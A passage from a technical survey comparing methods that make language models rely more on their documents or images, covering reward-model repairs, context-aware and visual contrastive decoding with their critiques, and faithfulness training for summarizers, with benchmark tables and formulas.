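A smaller test comes closer to measuring dependence on the prompt. The researchers lengthened helpful answers in two ways, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% with CARP. CARP also nearly eliminated the model's preference between long and short versions of the same answer.

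Two of these studies use RRM as a baseline, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the plain average of RewardBench's four categories, so the CARP figures differ slightly from those above.

| Study and base model | Ordinary training | RRM | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 80.6% | 84.2% | RRM |
| Mao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
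| Mao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 75.5% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |

RRM's average score matched or beat that of ordinary training in every comparison, but its safety and reasoning scores moved in opposite directions in different studies. In the original study, RRM raised safety by 5.4 points and lowered reasoning by 4.0. In Lu and colleagues' version for the 9-billion-parameter model, safety fell by 8.8 points and reasoning rose by 8.5. The original reward model receives both answers at once and can learn ties directly. Lu and colleagues' model scores each answer separately, so they had to add a different loss for ties, and they trained on a tenth as many original pairs. Because two versions of the same method produced such different category scores, a gain of a point or two in the average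 is weak evidence that one repair is better than another.

The effects on the answers users would see are even less certain. When the reward model chose the best of eight answers on AlpacaEval 2, CARP raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%, which is within the sampling error for 805 questions. Mao and colleagues' method produced a DPO model with a win rate of 40.6%, compared with 39.5% for RRM and 30.5% for ordinary reward training. Its advantage over RRM is about as large as the variation between runs.

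## The view that the correction belongs at generation time

The proposals so far all train either the language model or the reward model that guides it. Some researchers instead leave the weights alone and change how the language model picks each word. If a model's predictions change when it receives a document, the document is already influencing it, even if the change is too small to alter the answer. A program can run the model with and without the document, measure the difference between the predictions and enlarge it.

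The method works on any model whose word probabilities the developer can read, whatever caused the weak dependence. The first tests used models without preference tuning, so they are better evidence about the method than about damage from tuning.

### From generic replies to ignored documents

The idea began with chatbots that gave dull replies. "I don't know" fits almost any message, so a system that looks for the most probable reply will often choose it. Around 2016, Li and others proposed a mutual-information objective, which favours replies that the message makes more likely and gives low scores to those that are common whatever the message.

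Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applied the same idea to documents and called their method context-aware decoding. They wanted answers that follow the document, whereas Li and others had wanted more varied replies. In one of their examples, the language model LLaMA received a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that Argentina had won two. Image generators use a similar formula to make a picture follow its caption more closely.

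### How context-aware decoding works

Let $d$ be the document and $q$ the question. At each step, the model gives every possible next word $y$ a probability $p(y \mid d,q)$ with the document and $p(y \mid q)$ without it. Both also depend on the answer so far. The log of their ratio is the PMI between the document and the word. Context-aware decoding multiplies the ordinary probability by this ratio, raised to a power $\alpha$:

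$$\tilde p(y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid d,q)\left(\frac{p(y \mid d,q)}{p(y \mid q)}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{p(y \mid d,q)^{1+\alpha}}{p(y \mid q)^{\alpha}}$$

The results do not add up to one, so the program divides each by their sum. In practice it works with logits, the raw scores that the network produces before turning them into probabilities. It takes $1+\alpha$ times the logits with the document, subtracts $\alpha$ times the logits without it, and converts the result into probabilities. A weight of $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. If the document doesn't change the probabilities, the ratio is 1 for every word and the method has no effect, however large $\alpha$ is.

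Suppose only two words are possible. With the document, their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and without it they are 0.05 and 0.95. The document makes the first word eight times as likely, but the second is still more probable. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first word's score is $0.4^{1.5}/0.05^{0.5} = 1.131$ and the second's is $0.6^{1.5}/0.95^{0.5} = 0.477$. Dividing by their sum gives the first word a probability of 0.70. With $\alpha = 1$, it would be 0.89.

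The formula has the same form as the exact solution that DPO starts from, with the PMI as the reward and $1/\alpha$ as $\beta$. For a single word, context-aware decoding therefore gives the result that training with PMI as the reward would aim for. Over a whole answer the two differ, because decoding rescales the probabilities after every word, while the training objective is defined over complete answers.

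Decoding can also reverse some effects of preference tuning. The earlier reference model favours "white" over "brown" by 99 to 1 when given a picture of a white bear. Suppose that it favours "brown" by 2 to 1 with no picture, so the picture multiplies the odds of "white" by 198. Tuning then adds a response-only margin of 0.5 towards "brown", which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds of "brown" by $e^5$, or 148. The model now favours "brown" by 1.5 to 1 for the white bear. Because tuning shifts the odds equally with or without the picture, the picture's factor is still 198. Decoding with $\alpha = 0.5$ multiplies the odds of "white" by the square root of that factor, 14, and the model again favours "white", by about 9 to 1. But with the earlier example's margin of 3, a factor of 14 makes no practical difference.

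A ratio can also be large for a word that makes no sense. If a word has a probability of 0.001 with the document and 0.00001 without it, then at $\alpha = 1$ it gets the same score as a word with a probability of 0.1 in both cases. Many versions of the method therefore add a plausibility cutoff, which excludes any word whose ordinary probability is less than some fraction (often a tenth) of the most likely word's.

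### The first results

Shi and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used $\alpha = 0.5$ for summarizing news articles and $\alpha = 1$ for answering questions whose accompanying text contradicts what the model learned in training. They used FactKB, a trained classifier, to check whether the summaries agreed with the articles.

Shi and colleagues used two tests in which the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. In MemoTrap, the model is told to give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending, such as "early" after "Better late than". In NQ-Swap, each question comes with a supporting document in which the answer has been replaced with another name, and the new name counts as correct. They also used the original questions and documents, from a set called Natural Questions (NQ).

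| Test | LLaMA-30B, ordinary | LLaMA-30B, context-aware | FLAN-T5-11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5-11B, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DM summaries, FactKB | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| XSum summaries, FactKB | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| MemoTrap | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| NQ-Swap | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| NQ, original documents | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA gained far more than FLAN-T5, which had already learned to follow instructions and had trained on NQ. FLAN-T5 also got slightly worse on the original documents, where there was usually no conflict.

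The summarization baseline picked words at random from among the more likely ones. Raising probabilities to the power 1.5 tends to favour the top words, so part of the gain could have come from picking fewer unlikely words. Two later studies compared context-aware decoding with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. Context-aware decoding raised the FactKB score of Llama-3-8B on XSum from 47.6 to 67.2 in *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) and from 46.5 to 63.2 in *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), so the benefit is not just an effect of random sampling. In both studies, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference summary, fell by about one point.

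Shi and colleagues found that larger models in the OPT family gained more than smaller ones on the conflict tests. Gema and colleagues found the opposite for Llama 3. On NQ-Swap, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 60.6% to 74.2%, and the 70-billion-parameter model from 76.1% to 84.7%. The larger model already followed the altered documents more often, so it had less room to improve.

### Quality and speed

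In *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, Xu (2023) repeated the news experiments and added two sets of summaries that answer a particular question, one from debates and one from medical research. The table gives averages over eight models.

| Data | ROUGE-L, ordinary | ROUGE-L, α = 0.5 | FactKB, ordinary | FactKB, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debatepedia (debates) | 13.8 | 13.0 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
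| PubMedQA (medicine) | 24.0 | 23.1 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| CNN-DM (news) | 25.8 | 27.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| XSum (news) | 19.7 | 19.4 | 50.1 | 58.1 |

Agreement with the source improved on all four sets, but overlap with the reference summaries rose clearly on only one. Xu suggests that the references for the question-based sets use more wording that isn't in the source, so a model that stays closer to the source matches them less well. A model that simply copied more from its source could produce the same pattern.

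The averages include some larger losses. At a weight of 0.3, FLAN-T5-11B's ROUGE-L on the debates fell from 18.6 to 14.5, although its FactKB score rose from 33.9 to 43.0. On the medical questions, both FLAN-T5 models got slightly worse on both measures.

Context-aware decoding also runs the model twice for each token. On one graphics card, Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token for ordinary decoding and 0.077 for context-aware decoding. At those speeds, a 500-token answer would take about 39 seconds instead of 21. The number of calculations grows much less if the document is long, because the second pass leaves the document out. For a 1,000-token document, a 10-token question and a 100-token answer, Xu's formula gives about 10% more calculations. Running the two passes in parallel can save time but takes more memory.

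The developer also needs the model's logits, which commercial models that return only text don't provide. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), which raises the logits of words that the source supports, acknowledges the same limitation.

### Setting the weight word by word

A fixed weight treats every word alike, although documents settle some words and have little bearing on others. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, set the weight at each step according to how far the predictions with and without the document differ. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the weight is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

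$$\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. In the two-word example it is only 0.14, which raises the first word's probability from 0.40 to 0.49, so the second word remains slightly more likely. AdaCAD makes only a small correction unless the predictions differ greatly. At the beginning of a summary, the two predictions are often similar because the opening is generic, so Wang, Prasad and colleagues set a minimum weight of 0.3 for longer texts.

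Their results for Llama-3-8B show why a fixed weight can be a problem. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Test | Greedy decoding | Fixed weight of 1 | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 44.6 | 36.0 | 45.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 47.8 | 77.9 | 62.3 |
| TriviaQA | 85.7 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| PopQA | 80.5 | 74.3 | 81.3 |
| HotpotQA | 51.4 | 39.5 | 50.5 |
| TabMWP (tables) | 52.2 | 26.6 | 53.0 |
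| Average | 60.4 | 49.1 | 62.5 |

The fixed weight did best by far on the altered documents of NQ-Swap and worst on the other five tests. AdaCAD removed most of those losses, so for this model, adaptive weighting mainly made context-aware decoding safer to use by default. AdaCAD's advantage over greedy decoding comes entirely from NQ-Swap, and its average on the other five tests is 0.3 points lower than greedy decoding's.

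Gema and colleagues found no such loss on a version of NQ with supporting documents, where Llama-3-8B scored 69.7% with greedy decoding and 69.8% with context-aware decoding. They used the instruction-tuned model and counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. A fixed weight may therefore harm the exact form of an answer more than its content.

Their own method, DeCoRe, creates the contrast inside the model. Some attention heads specialize in copying information from earlier in the text. DeCoRe switches off the heads that do this most and uses the damaged model's predictions in place of predictions made without the document. It weights the correction by the entropy of the normal prediction, so the correction is strongest where the model is least certain. In the two-word example, the entropy is 0.67. On NQ-Swap, DeCoRe raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score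 to 66.1%, well below the 74.2% achieved by removing the document for the contrast. But DeCoRe also works when there is no separate document to remove. It improved the same model's accuracy on MemoTrap from 65.9% to 74.1%.

HICD leaves the chosen heads on but makes them spread their attention evenly. With Llama-3-8B, it roughly matched context-aware decoding on NQ-Swap and FactKB without lowering ROUGE-L. To find the heads, however, Jiang and colleagues needed pairs of right and wrong answers for each task, including false summaries written by GPT-4. This makes HICD less convenient than a method that needs no training data.

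Other successors refine where to intervene. CoCoA, which *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes alongside AdaCAD, also considers how much the document changes the model's uncertainty. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses the prediction made without the document at steps where the document barely changes it, so that small differences cannot flip a word. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that document and memory conflict mainly in the small fraction of steps that decide the answer. Correcting mainly those steps improved agreement with the document by 3 to 13 points over the best earlier training-free method, with gains in all 18 combinations of model and test.

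A large divergence shows that the document and the model's memory disagree, but not which is right. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in AdaCAD's formula gives the same weight. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) tested this with documents they had deliberately made wrong. The average weight was 0.375 when the model could answer correctly without the document and 0.367 when it could not, so AdaCAD can amplify a wrong document just as strongly when the model would otherwise have been right.

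### Contrasting pictures

Visual contrastive decoding, or VCD, which Leng and others introduced in 2023, adds random noise to the picture and subtracts the resulting predictions. If $z(v)$ and $z(v')$ are the logits for the original and noisy pictures, the new logits are

$$z(v) + \alpha\,\big(z(v) - z(v')\big)$$

This is the context-aware decoding formula with a damaged input instead of a missing one. The noise is meant to make the model rely on its language priors, so that the subtraction removes their influence. VCD also uses the plausibility cutoff.

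In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues remove the picture altogether and give the correction more weight as the answer gets longer. They had compared LLaVA's predictions with and without the picture during captioning. As a caption got longer, the two sets of predictions grew more alike and more invented objects appeared.

Their method, M3ID, treats this as forgetting. It assumes that the log probabilities with the picture, $l_c$, are a mixture of those from an ideal model that forgets nothing, $l^*$, and those without the picture, $l_u$:

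$$l_c = \gamma_t\, l^* + (1-\gamma_t)\, l_u, \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $t$ counts the tokens written so far and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting. Solving for the ideal model gives

$$l^* = l_c + \frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\,(l_c - l_u)$$

which is context-aware decoding with a weight of $e^{\lambda t} - 1$. If $\lambda$ were 0.01, the weight would be 0.11 after 10 tokens and 1.72 after 100.

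Predictions with and without the picture can also converge for a harmless reason. Once a caption mentions a stove and a sink, "kitchen" is easy to guess from the text alone. Favero and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A shrinking difference therefore does not by itself prove that the model has stopped using the picture. Captions may also name the obvious objects first and the doubtful ones later.

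Favero and colleagues report that, on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, M3ID reduced the percentage of invented objects in captions by 25% and improved accuracy by 21% on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Kan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CATCH*, found much smaller gains with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. On questions about randomly chosen objects in COCO photographs, accuracy was 84.1% for the base model, 85.4% with VCD and 86.0% with M3ID. On the adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that often appear with those in the picture, accuracy was 76.2%, 75.6% and 77.7%.

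### Whether the visual gains are real

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute VCD's success on POPE to two causes unrelated to better use of the picture.

The first is a shift towards "yes". Half the correct answers on POPE are "yes", but with greedy decoding LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the COCO questions about random objects. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions from another collection, GQA, the model already answered "yes" too often, 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

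When an object is hard to make out in the noisy picture, the model usually says it isn't there, so subtracting that prediction mostly removes support for "no" and shifts answers toward "yes". Yin and colleagues got similar gains by asking the model to answer "yes" if possible, and by changing the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. The second method scored 89.6% on the random COCO questions, higher than VCD.

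The other cause is the plausibility cutoff. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes", the wrong answer, 8.8%. Random sampling would sometimes pick "yes". With a cutoff at a tenth of the top probability, or 9.12%, "yes" is excluded and the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding. Many studies of contrastive decoding used sampling as their baseline, so their reported gains include this improvement.

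Yin and colleagues measured the cutoff's share of VCD's gain by using the cutoff without any contrast. On GQA's three sets of questions, VCD raised LLaVA-7B's accuracy by 2.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points over sampling, and the cutoff alone raised it by 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2. The cutoff accounts for nearly all of the gain on two sets and a little over half on the other, where the shift towards "yes" may explain the rest.

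The same problem probably affects the figures from *CATCH*. For the same model and the same kinds of COCO question, Yin and colleagues report 87.1% and 83.6% with greedy decoding alone, higher than Kan and colleagues' results for either VCD or M3ID. Other details of the two set-ups may also differ.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested more directly whether VCD ignores the picture, since a trick that does as well as VCD on one benchmark does not prove that it does. They took the POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" and checked whether VCD pushed harder against the wrong answers than against the right ones. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, VCD pushed harder against the wrong one 52% of the time, about what chance would give. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers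 further towards "yes". Adding the same constant to every question produced higher accuracy than VCD or two related methods.

They also extended the test to captions and newer models. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, with its cutoff | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
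| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Captions had fewer errors with the cutoff alone, so the contrast made things worse here. Replacing the contrast with random numbers of a similar size gave 51.4% on LLaVA, also better than VCD. Bendre and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that the model can often still detect whether an object is present in the noisy picture, so subtracting one prediction from the other cancels much of the useful information.

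The critique does not cover every visual method. Bendre and colleagues studied the internal effects in only one model, and neither team tested M3ID. Kan and colleagues' method, CATCH, uses a separate segmentation model to divide the picture into parts, then selects the most informative part for each word. It scored 90.4% on the random COCO questions, which is higher than Yin and colleagues' greedy result, but it scored about the same as greedy on the adversarial questions. On the random questions, its "yes" answers became more accurate without becoming more frequent, so a shift towards "yes" cannot explain that gain. *Mask What Matters* (2026) likewise replaces general noise with masks aligned to objects.

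The critique also doesn't carry over easily to documents. On NQ-Swap the answers are names instead of "yes" or "no", and Wang, Prasad and colleagues used greedy decoding for every method, so neither of the causes that Yin and colleagues identified explains the rise from 47.8% to 77.9% with a fixed weight. Removing a document also removes the altered name completely, whereas a noisy photograph may still show the object.

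### Decoding compared with training

Ko and colleagues compare their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with those of several decoding methods. Besides VCD, these include OPERA, which penalizes a pattern of attention linked to hallucination, and DoLa, which contrasts the model's final layer with earlier ones. Both columns give the percentage of responses with hallucinations.

| Method | Object HalBench | AMBER |
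|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| VCD | 51.3 | 39.8 |
| OPERA | 45.3 | 28.5 |
| DoLa | 44.0 | 27.7 |
| Plain DPO | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 |

VCD barely changed the first figure and made the second worse, which fits the critique. Plain DPO did much better than any of the decoding methods on Object HalBench, but only slightly better than DoLa on AMBER.

The decoding methods used no training examples, while DPO learned from about 8,600 preference pairs designed to reduce invented objects, the error that Object HalBench measures. C²-DPO also had the captions, which plain DPO lacked. The table therefore shows that training on suitable data can achieve far more than these decoding methods, but not which approach makes better use of the same information. It also leaves out M3ID.

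A developer does preference tuning once, and the tuned model then runs at its normal speed. Contrastive decoding needs no preparation but uses extra computation for every answer. However, it lets the developer choose the weight for each request, such as a high weight for summarizing a contract and zero for a question that needs no document.

A developer can also combine training with correction at generation time, since a tuned model's predictions with and without its input can still be compared. Favero and colleagues used DPO, without any human labels, to train LLaVA to prefer continuations that depended more on the picture. M3ID alone reduced invented objects by 25%, and adding this training raised the reduction to 28%.

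## The view that training should check a summary against its source

A summary has to follow from its source document, which the developer also has, so some researchers compare the two directly during training instead of relying on people's choices between summaries. A summary stating that an airline's profits fell by 12% passes only if the article supports it. The same summary would fail with most other articles, so a model can't earn the reward just by favouring certain wording, unless that wording is so vague that almost any source supports it.

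Human preferences don't reliably provide this check. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, and the resulting summaries of Reddit posts outperformed human-written ones. But *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) found that tuning the language model GPT-J on the same comparisons made its summaries less faithful to their sources. Their score from AlignScore, a trained model that rates how well a source supports a summary, fell from 89.2 out of 100 to 83.1 with reinforcement learning and to 88.1 with DPO.

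Some developers have a second model judge whether the source supports each summary, and use that judgment as the reward. Others deliberately generate unfaithful summaries and use them as the rejected answers in preference pairs.

### An entailment judge as the reward

A text entails a statement if someone who accepts the text should also accept the statement. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a classifier trained to recognize entailment as the reward for a summarizer. For an article $x$ and a finished summary $y$, the total reward is

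$$r(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x,y) + \alpha\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{sup}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ is the summarizer after ordinary supervised training, and the second term is the usual penalty for moving away from it. Raising the entailment probability from 0.01 to 0.9 raises its logarithm by 4.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, that gain outweighs the penalty unless the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities has grown by more than about 40. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the limit is 18.

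The main tests used XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. The opening often contains facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model trained to imitate it also learns to add unsupported details. The table shows results for a summarizer with 11 billion parameters. Q², which was not used in training, checks a summary by answering questions about it from the source. The last three columns show human ratings of 100 summaries per model, with three raters for each.

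| Training | Entailed, by the judge | Q² | ROUGE-L | Supported by the article | Contains what matters | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 41.1 | 37.6 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Supervised, on entailed summaries only | 74.5% | 43.0 | 36.2 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 48.4 | 37.3 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 54.8 | 34.8 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

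Using the same judge to remove unsupported summaries from the training data helped much less than using it as a reward. The fall in ROUGE-L at the lower $\alpha$ is not a serious concern, because the raters found that only 23.6% of the BBC's opening sentences were supported by the rest of the article.

Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries for which the judge's verdict changed during training. The model had dropped a detail in 27 of them and replaced one with something broader in 13, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". Leaving out doubtful details makes a summary less likely to contain errors without improving the model's understanding of the article. The raters seemed to like the result for one-sentence summaries, but a model with 220 million parameters left out too much, producing summaries about half as long as the references.

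### CLIFF and manufactured errors

An earlier method trained summarizers to tell correct summaries from incorrect ones. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, took each human-written summary and made a second correct version by translating it into German and back. They created incorrect versions in four ways:

- swapping a name for another of the same kind from the article
- masking names or relations and having a language model fill the gaps without the article
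- cutting the summary off before a name or relation and having a summarizer write a new ending
- collecting a summarizer's own outputs in which it had given a name or number a low probability

The last method came from a study of 600 summaries, in which the first word of an invented name or number tended to be less probable than the first word of a correct one.

The training loss uses the summarizer's internal representation of each summary. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ represent the two correct versions and each $h_k$ an incorrect one, the loss for the first version is

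$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_1,h_2)}}{e^{\cos(h_1,h_2)} + \sum_k e^{\cos(h_1,h_k)}}$$

where cos, the cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The loss falls as the correct versions move together and the incorrect ones move away. CLIFF adds it to the usual supervised loss.

For BART, an older summarization model, low-confidence outputs worked best on XSum. Human judges compared CLIFF's summaries of 100 XSum articles with those from ordinary training. They rated CLIFF's summary more factual in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. They rated it more informative in 8.7% and less informative in 13.0%, so some of the gain in factuality may have come from leaving out content. On 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, CLIFF did better on both measures.

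Using summaries of other articles as the incorrect examples worked about as well as using realistic errors on CNN/DailyMail, but not on XSum, where 21.7% of the summaries were more factual and 10.3% were less factual. Realistic errors therefore seem to help mainly when summaries are more abstractive, meaning they rephrase the source instead of copying it.

### SCOPE

SCOPE uses the model's own habits to make the errors. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, start with a pretrained language model and a set of documents with human-written summaries. The method has three stages:

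1. Fine-tune the model on half of the examples, so that it learns to summarize.
2. For each document in the other half, write an unfaithful summary one token at a time. With probability $\alpha$, the next token comes from the original model, which sees only the summary so far. Otherwise it comes from the fine-tuned model, which also sees the document.
3. Apply DPO to the fine-tuned model, with the human-written summary as the chosen answer and the mixed text as the rejected one.

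Context-aware decoding subtracts the prediction made without the source, whereas SCOPE mixes it in to produce errors it can train against.

One of the paper's examples, a description of a table of South Carolina governors, shows the effect of $\alpha$. With no noise, the text correctly says that Daniel Henry Chamberlain was the 76th governor. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it adds that he was the first elected by popular vote, which the table doesn't support. At 0.4, it calls him the first woman elected governor in the United States, and at 0.8 it is about a discovery by a Japanese astronomer.

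When $\alpha$ was too low, the two answers were so similar that DPO made both less likely, and the model began to repeat itself. When $\alpha$ was too high, the model could separate the pair easily and learned little. Duong and colleagues got the best results with values between 0.4 and 0.6. Researchers look for the same balance in hard negatives for images.

They tested SCOPE on chat conversations (SAMSum), BBC articles (XSum) and medical papers (PubMed). These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

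| Method | AlignScore, SAMSum | AlignScore, XSum | AlignScore, PubMed | ROUGE-L, SAMSum | ROUGE-L, XSum | ROUGE-L, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 80.7 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 45.2 | 34.9 | 24.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 81.7 | 57.6 | 52.7 | 45.0 | 33.7 | 22.5 |
| CLIFF | 81.3 | 57.5 | 45.6 | 44.7 | 35.6 | 24.0 |
| SCOPE | 83.7 | 65.1 | 58.2 | 42.2 | 27.6 | 24.0 |

GPT-4 also judged SCOPE's summaries more faithful than those from supervised training, by 61% to 36% on XSum and 75% to 3% on PubMed, with the rest ties. Human raters compared only descriptions of tables, preferring SCOPE's in 40% of 125 cases and the supervised model's in 15%. Neither comparison measured overall quality, so the large fall in ROUGE-L on XSum is hard to interpret.

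Much of the problem on XSum may come from imitating its reference summaries, which SCOPE still uses as the chosen answers. When Duong and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on general instructions instead, it scored 84.7 on XSum before SCOPE and 86.6 after.

SCOPE also never checks a finished summary against its source. It assumes the mixed text is worse, and a model trained with DPO could learn to recognize that text by its abrupt changes of subject. Repeating the training with the documents removed would show how much of the gain depends on them.

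### Pairs from different decoding methods

Choi and colleagues' method, model-based preference optimization (MPO), rests on a similar assumption. The chosen summary comes from beam search, which keeps several likely partial texts at each step and returns the most likely complete one it finds. The rejected summary comes from random sampling. Beam search usually produces the more faithful summary, so MPO needs no human labels or judge.

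On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries, MPO raised AlignScore from 89.2 to 91.6 for GPT-J and from 87.9 to 92.1 for Mistral-7B, but only from 84.9 to 85.3 for Llama-2-7B. Gains on XSum ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 points. ROUGE-L changed little.

Human raters preferred MPO's summary to that of a model tuned with DPO on human preferences in 51 of 100 cases. This is weak evidence of which is better overall, because the researchers had chosen 50 cases in which AlignScore clearly favoured MPO and 50 in which it clearly favoured the other model.

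The rejected texts for GPT-J were close to random, with an average AlignScore of 24.7. A model could probably recognize them without reading the post. More similar pairs would prevent this, but when Choi and colleagues used greedy decoding for the rejected summary, training collapsed and AlignScore fell to 52.0. They attributed the collapse to the similarity of the two summaries.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, point instead to wrong labels. Beam search produces more faithful summaries on average, but when two summaries are similar, the beam search one is often not the more faithful. They score both summaries against the source with two metrics that need little compute, one for similarity of meaning and one for entailment. They keep only the pairs that both metrics rank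 the same way, which removes about 30% of pairs, and then train with ordinary DPO.

An experiment with BART on XSum compared the two ways of labelling on pairs of summaries from beam search and greedy decoding. AlignScore was 61.9 before tuning. It fell to 36.3 when the beam-search summary was always labelled the winner, and rose to 86.1 when the labels were based on the metrics. This is strong evidence for checking summaries against their source. Once the labels were more accurate, similar pairs also worked better than dissimilar ones. AlignScore was 86.6 with the two best beam-search results and 72.0 with beam search paired with random sampling.

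### Smaller gains for newer models

The improvement was much smaller for models that were already more faithful. The table shows AlignScore before and after tuning with Ye and colleagues' method, and how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the tuned model's summary overall.

| Model | XSum, before | XSum, after | XSum, preferred | TL;DR, before | TL;DR, after | TL;DR, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
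| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% | 84.9 | 94.2 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% | 89.6 | 93.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% | 91.4 | 93.5 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% | 89.1 | 90.9 | 40.8% |

GPT-4o-mini preferred the original model in seven of the eight comparisons. Ye and colleagues found that it favoured more detailed summaries, while their summaries left out details to avoid errors. They regard some of those details as unnecessary, but for the two newest models a gain of 1 to 3 points seems small compared with the loss in overall preference.

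*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) found the same pattern within one family of models, Qwen2.5. The rejected summaries were good ones with false names and unsupported statements inserted. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, faithfulness was 0.73 after supervised training and 0.77 after DPO. The scores were 0.84 and 0.86 for the 1.5 billion model, but did not differ for the 3 billion (0.93) or 7 billion (0.96) models. The larger models had little room to improve on this test, so harder documents might still reveal a benefit.

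### The copying objection

A sentence copied from the source nearly always passes an entailment check. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports that summaries made of extracts scored highest on an automatic faithfulness test, while paraphrased summaries overlapped more with reference answers.

Several methods above do encourage copying. When Choi and colleagues repeated MPO for three rounds, the summaries became more faithful but also copied more text from the posts. One third-round summary was almost identical to the post's title. Duong and colleagues note that SCOPE tends to quote parts of XSum articles, which could explain some of its fall in ROUGE-L. Neither their main metrics nor those of Ye and colleagues measure copying.

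Roit and colleagues measured coverage, the share of a summary's words that also appear in the article, and density, which roughly tracks the length of copied passages. Coverage rose from 68.9% to 75.0% at the lower $\alpha$, and density rose from 0.79 to 0.98, so long copied passages can't explain the improvement. Their model started from XSum's abstractive style, and the penalty for departing from the supervised model discouraged it from changing that style.

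Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied the problem in a related task, writing long answers from retrieved passages. Their reward is the share of sentences that the passages support. If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and original sentences with support, the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

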